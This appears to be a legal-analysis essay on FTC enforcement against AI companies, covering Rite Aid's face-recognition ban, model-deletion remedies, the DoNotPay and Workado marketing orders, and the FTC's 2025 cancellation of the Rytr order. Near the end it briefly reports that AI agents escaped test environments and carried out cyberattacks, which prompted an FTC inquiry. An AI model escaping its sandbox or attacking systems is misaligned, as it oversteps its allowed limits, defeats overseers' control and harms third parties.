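Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, bought face recognition technology from two vendors and used it to identify people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy, controlled the quality of its images or properly trained employees. The system matched a Black woman to an image that Rite Aid had labelled "a white lady with blonde hair". After another false match, an employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

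The Rite Aid case was the first in which the FTC alleged that a company's use of AI was unfair under Section 5. The complaint did not directly allege that Rite Aid had collected the photos illegally. The order banned the company from using face recognition for five years and required it to delete the photos, videos and anything derived from them. If Rite Aid used other automated biometric security systems, it had to monitor them, tell customers about them, handle complaints and limit how long it kept the data.

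Christina Lee, a legal scholar at George Washington University, argues that the name "algorithmic disgorgement" now covers two remedies. Data-based disgorgement addresses how a company made a model, and it resembles the rule that excludes illegally obtained evidence from criminal trials. Use-based disgorgement addresses what a model does once people use it, and it resembles a product recall. The Rite Aid order combines them, because the alleged wrong was the use of one system but the deletion clause covered models derived from the data that system collected. The order did not require deletion of the vendors' underlying model unless someone had trained it further on those data.

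Lee's main objection to deletion orders is that AI systems have supply chains, in which one company may collect the data, another train a model, a third adapt it and a fourth use it. An order to delete a model may therefore not affect the company at fault. Rite Aid did not develop models, so an order to delete them had little effect on it. Much of the alleged harm also came from Rite Aid's own decisions, such as where to use face recognition. About 80 percent of its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but most of the stores with face recognition were in areas where another group was the largest. Even a perfectly accurate system would have subjected customers in those areas to more surveillance.

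This criticism is strong against the model clause but weaker against the order to delete photos. The photos included the watchlist that Rite Aid compared its customers against, and some entries had produced many false alerts. Deleting the photos removed one source of the harm, and the five-year ban dealt with the company's conduct more directly.

Deletion can also disable harmless products. If a CV-screening tool discriminates because of its underlying general language model, destroying that model would also disable a harmless email summariser built on it. In *Jotwell*, Kaminski summarised Lee's comparison with product recalls, which can involve a warning or a repair before a seller has to withdraw the product. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Lee (2026) discussed comparable options for AI, including further training to change a model's behaviour, adjusting its outputs, and machine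 unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model.

### A hypothetical: 2 percent of the training data

Suppose a developer trains a general language model partly on messages from users of its messaging app, despite having promised not to. These messages make up 2 percent of the training data. A second company, unaware of this, licenses a copy of the model and fine-tunes it (trains it further) to draft insurance letters. The FTC settles with the developer on the same terms as Everalbum.

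The developer would have to delete the messages and the entire model, because it developed the model "in part" with unlawful data. The second company's version also derives from that data, but that company did not sign the order. If the FTC used the Rite Aid clause, the developer would have to tell the second company to delete its version. Lee notes that it is unclear what would happen if the recipient refused. The FTC might have to bring a separate case and prove that the second company had itself broken the law. If the second company instead ran its version on the developer's servers, it could lose its product without any order against it.

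The developer would lose what it spent on training, and the second company might lose its fine-tuning work and its customers. The second company could try to recover those losses from the developer, depending on their contract. The app's users would receive nothing from the deletion itself. If a data broker had taken the messages and sold them to an unsuspecting developer, the broker might lose very little under an order to delete the model.

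Wilf-Townsend considers the remedy potentially disproportionate because the developer can lose far more than the unlawful data contributed. If the model is worth $100 million and every part of the data contributed equally, the messages account for $2 million of its value. Deletion would cost the developer 50 times that amount. But data rarely contribute equally. If the unlawful 2 percent consisted of insurance letters and the developer sold the model mainly to insurers, those letters might account for most of its value.

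Removing the messages' influence through unlearning would not satisfy the Everalbum wording, because the developer would still have built the model partly with those messages. Ring's exception would not obviously help either, because deleting a model is technically easy, but removing the effect of some of its training data while preserving the rest is difficult. Unlearning methods remain immature. Retraining without the messages would give a cleaner result but cost much more.

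Wilf-Townsend would have courts estimate how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data, then weigh the company's culpability, the hardship to everyone affected and the alternatives. Kaminski replies that deletion is attractive because it avoids such difficult calculations. A settlement could avoid some of this difficulty by giving the developer a deadline to retrain the model or prove that unlearning had worked, and requiring deletion if it did neither. That would put the burden of proof on the company that broke its promise and give the second company time to adapt. Immediate deletion would be easier to justify if the developer had knowingly taken the messages because they were especially valuable.

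### Evidence for claims about AI products

The FTC's settlements over AI marketing rest on a narrower and better established rule, that a company needs evidence for objective claims about its product. DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that it had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched that of a human lawyer. Under an order that became final in 2025, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop claiming that the service performed like a real lawyer unless it could prove the claim. Lee notes that commissioners from both parties unanimously supported all but one of the AI cases that the agency announced alongside DoNotPay's in September 2024.

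Workado claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing on general-purpose text found an accuracy of 53 percent, little better than guessing. Workado had trained the tool on academic text but sold it for many kinds of writing. Its 2025 consent order requires the company to have competent and reliable evidence for future claims about effectiveness. Other companies should test their products on the kinds of material customers will use them for.

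The FTC also acted against Cox Media Group, a broadcasting and advertising company that had claimed a service called "Active Listening" could target advertisements using conversations picked up by smart devices. The final orders, in August 2026, required payments totaling $930,000.

For companies that did not sign the orders, these cases are a better guide than the deletion cases. The duty to have evidence for advertising claims is much older than AI, and a company can tell in advance whether it has tested a claim. But the duty applies only to claims the company chooses to make. The order against Workado does not set a minimum accuracy for AI detectors, so it would not by itself stop the company from selling a tool that was right 53 percent of the time and advertising that figure.

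The marketing cases also do not settle whether a developer may train a model on personal information copied from public websites, what consent it needs, or which tests it must run before release. Everalbum's order comes closest to settling the consent question. Before using people's biometric information to train face recognition, the company must explain every intended use separately from its privacy policy and obtain their express agreement. That duty binds Everalbum and its successors but does not apply to products offered only outside the United States.

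## Whether the FTC keeps to its own settlements

Solove and Hartzog's argument depends on the FTC standing by its settlements. On 22 December 2025, only a year after finalizing an AI settlement with Rytr, the FTC cancelled it, having concluded that the company had not broken the law.

### How the FTC can reopen an order

Section 5(b) of the FTC Act lets the Commission alter or cancel a final order if changed facts, changed law or the public interest requires it. The Commission can add duties as well as remove them. It normally begins with an "order to show cause", in which it explains to the company what it proposes to change and why. The company has 30 days to answer. If the company does not object, or objects without disputing any facts, the Commission can decide without a hearing. If a court entered the settlement as a consent decree, the FTC must persuade a judge to change it.

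A new majority can easily meet the public interest test for reopening an order. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, which ended the Rytr settlement, cites a 1967 appeals court ruling that reopening an order requires no "higher standard of public interest" than issuing it. Commissioners who disagree with their predecessors therefore need not wait for new evidence or a new court decision.

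Courts overrule precedents under tighter constraints. They do so while deciding a dispute between opposing parties, and the earlier judgment usually still binds the people it named. Judges also weigh reasons to keep a precedent. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) lists the quality of the precedent's reasoning, its consistency with other cases, how workable it is and how much people have relied on it. When the FTC reopened Rytr's order, it weighed only the need to change the order against the need to keep it, and did not discuss whether other companies had relied on it.

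The FTC can modify an order without rejecting the legal theory behind it, for example because a duty in the order is out of date. In Rytr's case it also rejected the theory, so the decision matters to companies that never signed the order.

### The complaint against Rytr

Rytr sold a writing assistant with 43 tools for producing emails, blog posts and other text. From April 2021, one of these tools wrote customer reviews. A user entered a few keywords and chose a tone, and Rytr produced up to three drafts. In an example from the FTC's *Complaint*, a user typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and Rytr's draft praised the shampoo for reducing shedding and making the dog's coat shinier.

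Subscribers could generate unlimited text for $29 a month. According to the FTC, 24 of them had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One produced over 39,200 in a single month for "replica" designer handbags and watches, and another produced over 83,000 for packing and moving services.

The FTC announced two charges against Rytr in September 2024. It alleged that Rytr was indirectly liable for deception because it had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive people. It also alleged unfairness, on the grounds that Rytr's tool was likely to fill the market with fake reviews and had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use".

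Rytr agreed to settle. During the comment period, the consumer group Truth in Advertising (2024) stressed the damage that fake reviews do to markets, whether or not people use AI to write them. *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024), from the software industry's trade association, SIIA, supported four other AI cases that the FTC had announced at the same time, but shared the concerns of the two commissioners who had dissented in the Rytr case.

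The FTC finalized its *Decision and Order* against Rytr on 16 December 2024, by three votes to two. The order banned Rytr from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or advertised for that purpose. Rytr had already withdrawn its review-generating tool and could keep the rest of its product. The company paid nothing but had to keep records and report on its compliance after a year.

### The dissents

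Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that the majority's theory would also condemn the makers of pencils and word processors, since someone could use them to write a false review. In his reading of the precedents, a supplier is liable if its product is inherently deceptive or has no real use except deception, or if it passes on misleading statements of its own. A supplier of a product with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law. He compared Rytr's tool to the Betamax video recorder, whose maker the Supreme Court cleared of copyright infringement in 1984 because the machine had substantial lawful uses. He also raised free speech concerns and thought it was too early for the FTC to regulate AI aggressively.

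Melissa Holyoak joined his dissent and wrote her own about the unfairness charge, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024). She pointed out that the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted any of the drafts. She thought the majority had treated drafts as finished reviews and ignored the drafts' benefits. For instance, a dog owner who read the shampoo draft might remember that their own dog had started to shed more, and correct the draft to say so.

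Holyoak also warned the FTC against using settlements to advance claims that a court would probably reject. Other companies "track such settlements", she wrote, and may change their conduct for fear of future enforcement. Like Solove and Hartzog, she thought that settlements influence companies that do not sign them, but she considered this a reason for restraint.

The dissenters identified gaps in the complaint. Still, it is hard to believe that a subscriber who generated 39,200 reviews of replica goods in a month was drafting honest opinions, and the FTC does not have to prove that a deceptive practice fooled anyone. The majority could have alleged that Rytr had reason to know what its heaviest users were doing. It could also have sought a limit on the number of reviews per customer instead of a ban.

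### Why the FTC cancelled the order

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and to seek to modify or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". By December Ferguson was chairman and Mark Meador was the only other commissioner. They voted 2–0 to set aside Rytr's order, according to the FTC. Rytr consented and waived the show-cause procedure, so the Commission did not have to hear anyone defend the order.

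The FTC's main reason was that the complaint had not described a violation of Section 5. It said that Rytr had not written deceptive marketing material for its customers, that the tool had legitimate uses, and that the FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew or should have known of any unlawful use. On unfairness, it found that the complaint had not shown that substantial injury was likely and had dismissed the tool's benefits without evidence. The FTC reasoned that an order without an underlying violation protected nobody, so any burden it placed on innovation was undue. Because the FTC gave no evidence that the order had held back Rytr or any other developer, its argument about innovation depends almost entirely on its legal argument.

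There is a good case that the 2025 decision was an ordinary correction of an error. Ferguson and Holyoak had published the same objections ten months before the AI Action Plan, when they were in the minority. They relied on a 1963 appeals court decision about a clockmaker and the Commission's 1999 statement in a case against Shell Oil, among other authorities. On this view, the 2025 decision restored precedent that the 2024 majority had departed from. If the Commission could not correct such mistakes, Rytr would have stayed under a ban for another 19 years.

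This defence justifies the result more convincingly than it shows that the agency was consistent. The Commission's membership and White House policy had changed, but the FTC did not rely on any new fact about Rytr or new court ruling. Because Rytr settled in 2024 and consented in 2025, no court ruled on either majority's reading of Section 5.

A small developer that closed a tool like Rytr's after reading the settlement in early 2025 would have lost nearly a year of sales. It could now reopen the tool, and if the FTC sued, it could cite the 2025 decision to argue that it had not had fair notice. But a future Commission could return to the 2024 theory. The developer's customers would have clearer guidance, because a 2024 FTC rule prohibits fake reviews regardless of who writes them. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* notes that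 the agency also sent companies a letter stressing compliance with that rule.

### Which orders are more secure

*FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, described the decision as the agency's first action to implement the AI Action Plan. The plan's instruction is broad enough to cover the orders that require companies to delete algorithms, but the reasoning in Rytr would not easily justify setting them aside. The FTC accused Everalbum of deceiving its own users, so the case did not depend on what someone else might do with its product. In the Rite Aid case, the agency described actual harm to shoppers, whereas in Rytr's it had not identified a single published review. Some deletion terms, such as Ring's, are also in court orders that the Commission cannot cancel on its own.

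Orders about AI marketing look least likely to be set aside. Ferguson supported the DoNotPay settlement in 2024, and when the FTC set aside Rytr's order, it cited the DoNotPay order as an example of enforcement it would continue. The FTC later took similar action against Cox Media Group. A lawyer can therefore better judge whether a settlement will last by looking at how commissioners voted as well as at its terms.

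### Trump v. Slaughter

To protect the FTC from sudden changes of direction, Congress gave commissioners seven-year terms and allowed the president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Commission has typically had three members from the president's party and two from the other. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Alvaro Bedoya and Rebecca Slaughter, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter had earlier argued for deleting algorithms, and both had been in the majority that approved Rytr's order.

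Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three. It held that the FTC exercises executive power and that the president must be able to remove those who exercise it. It overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld the commissioners' protection. The majority argued that removal keeps officials accountable to the president, and the president accountable to the people. In a dissent quoted by Ballotpedia, Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that the Constitution's text and history, long practice and the Court's precedents allowed Congress to limit the grounds for dismissal.

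The ruling did not cause the Rytr decision, which came six months earlier. The firings may not have changed the outcome either. If Slaughter and Bedoya had stayed, Trump could still have filled former chair Lina Khan's seat, and a Republican majority could have cancelled the order by three votes to two. But someone would probably have written a dissent defending the order, which would have given companies and courts both sides of the argument, as they had in 2024.

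Before the ruling, a new president could choose a new chair at once but had to wait for a vacancy to change the majority. The president can now remove opponents immediately, so commissioners who resist an instruction like the one in the AI Action Plan risk dismissal. The BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC* reports that Justice Elena Kagan had warned in September 2025 of the loss of the agencies' "bipartisanship and independence". The FTC may become more consistent within one presidency, since all its members must answer to the same person, but less consistent from one presidency to the next.

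### Whether 20 years is too long

Rytr's order would have run until December 2044, or longer if the government had sued over a violation in the meantime. That is a long time to ban one feature of an AI product, because technology and business models can change completely while the terms stay the same. A company under such an order must also keep filing reports that its competitors do not have to file. An order that also requires outside assessments every two years can cost a company much more than Rytr's would have.

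Long orders deter repeat violations, which matters because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for its first violation. Facebook's 2019 fine was for violating a 2012 order. If that order had lasted five years, it would have expired in 2017, before the Cambridge Analytica scandal became widely known.

The FTC could keep most of this deterrent at lower cost by ending assessments and routine reports early for companies with a clean record, while keeping the ban on the original misconduct in force for 20 years. The standard wording in Rytr's order already allows individual terms to expire sooner. This would be more predictable than relying on a new majority to release companies from their orders. Twenty years covers five presidential terms, and after Rytr a company under a disputed order has reason to ask the FTC to lift it whenever control of the Commission changes.

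### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

Ferguson argued in 2024 that the FTC should hold back because AI was new and poorly understood. Under his leadership, the agency is now investigating the largest developers over the risks their technology poses to consumers. It confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had each reported that AI agents had escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

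On 14 October the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that it wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). These demands are not accusations, and other developers cannot learn from them what Section 5 requires, because the FTC would set out its legal theory only in a complaint.

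The Rytr decision gives some idea of what that theory could be. If an AI agent attacks a website during a developer's own tests, no customer has misused the product, so the developer could not use the argument that helped Rytr. If a customer uses an agent to commit fraud, the FTC's 2025 reasoning implies that the developer is liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the fraud. In either case, an unfairness charge would also require substantial injury to consumers, which a contained test failure might not cause.

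### White House commitments and state laws

*US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that technology leaders signed a self-regulatory AI accord at the White House the day before the FTC confirmed its investigation. The FTC might be able to hold companies to such commitments, much as it held them to their privacy policies in its early cases. It would have to show that a company broke a reasonably specific promise that mattered to consumers, and few people choose a chatbot because of a pledge made to the president. The FTC's case would be stronger if the company had repeated the pledge in its advertising, and it would rest on the same theory as the DoNotPay order.

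Ferguson also co-chairs the president's new Super Intelligence Force, which announced in October that AI companies must report and fix security incidents immediately. The requirement did not come from an FTC order or rule, so ignoring it would not automatically violate Section 5.

The FTC's role toward state law is more contested. President Trump ordered the agency to issue a policy statement on AI, and the 2026 proposal concerns developers that alter their models' outputs to satisfy state laws. The theory is that such changes can deceive users who expect an unaltered answer. The theory is weak when the developer openly discloses the change, because a reasonable user would then know about it.

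TechFreedom's *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), a letter from a technology think tank to Ferguson and Meador, cited Trump's own 2019 executive order requiring agencies to treat guidance as non-binding "both in law and in practice" and to take public input into account when appropriate. After *Loper Bright*, judges would not have to defer to the FTC's statement on whether Section 5 overrides a state law. States can still enforce their own consumer protection statutes. On the day the FTC sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.
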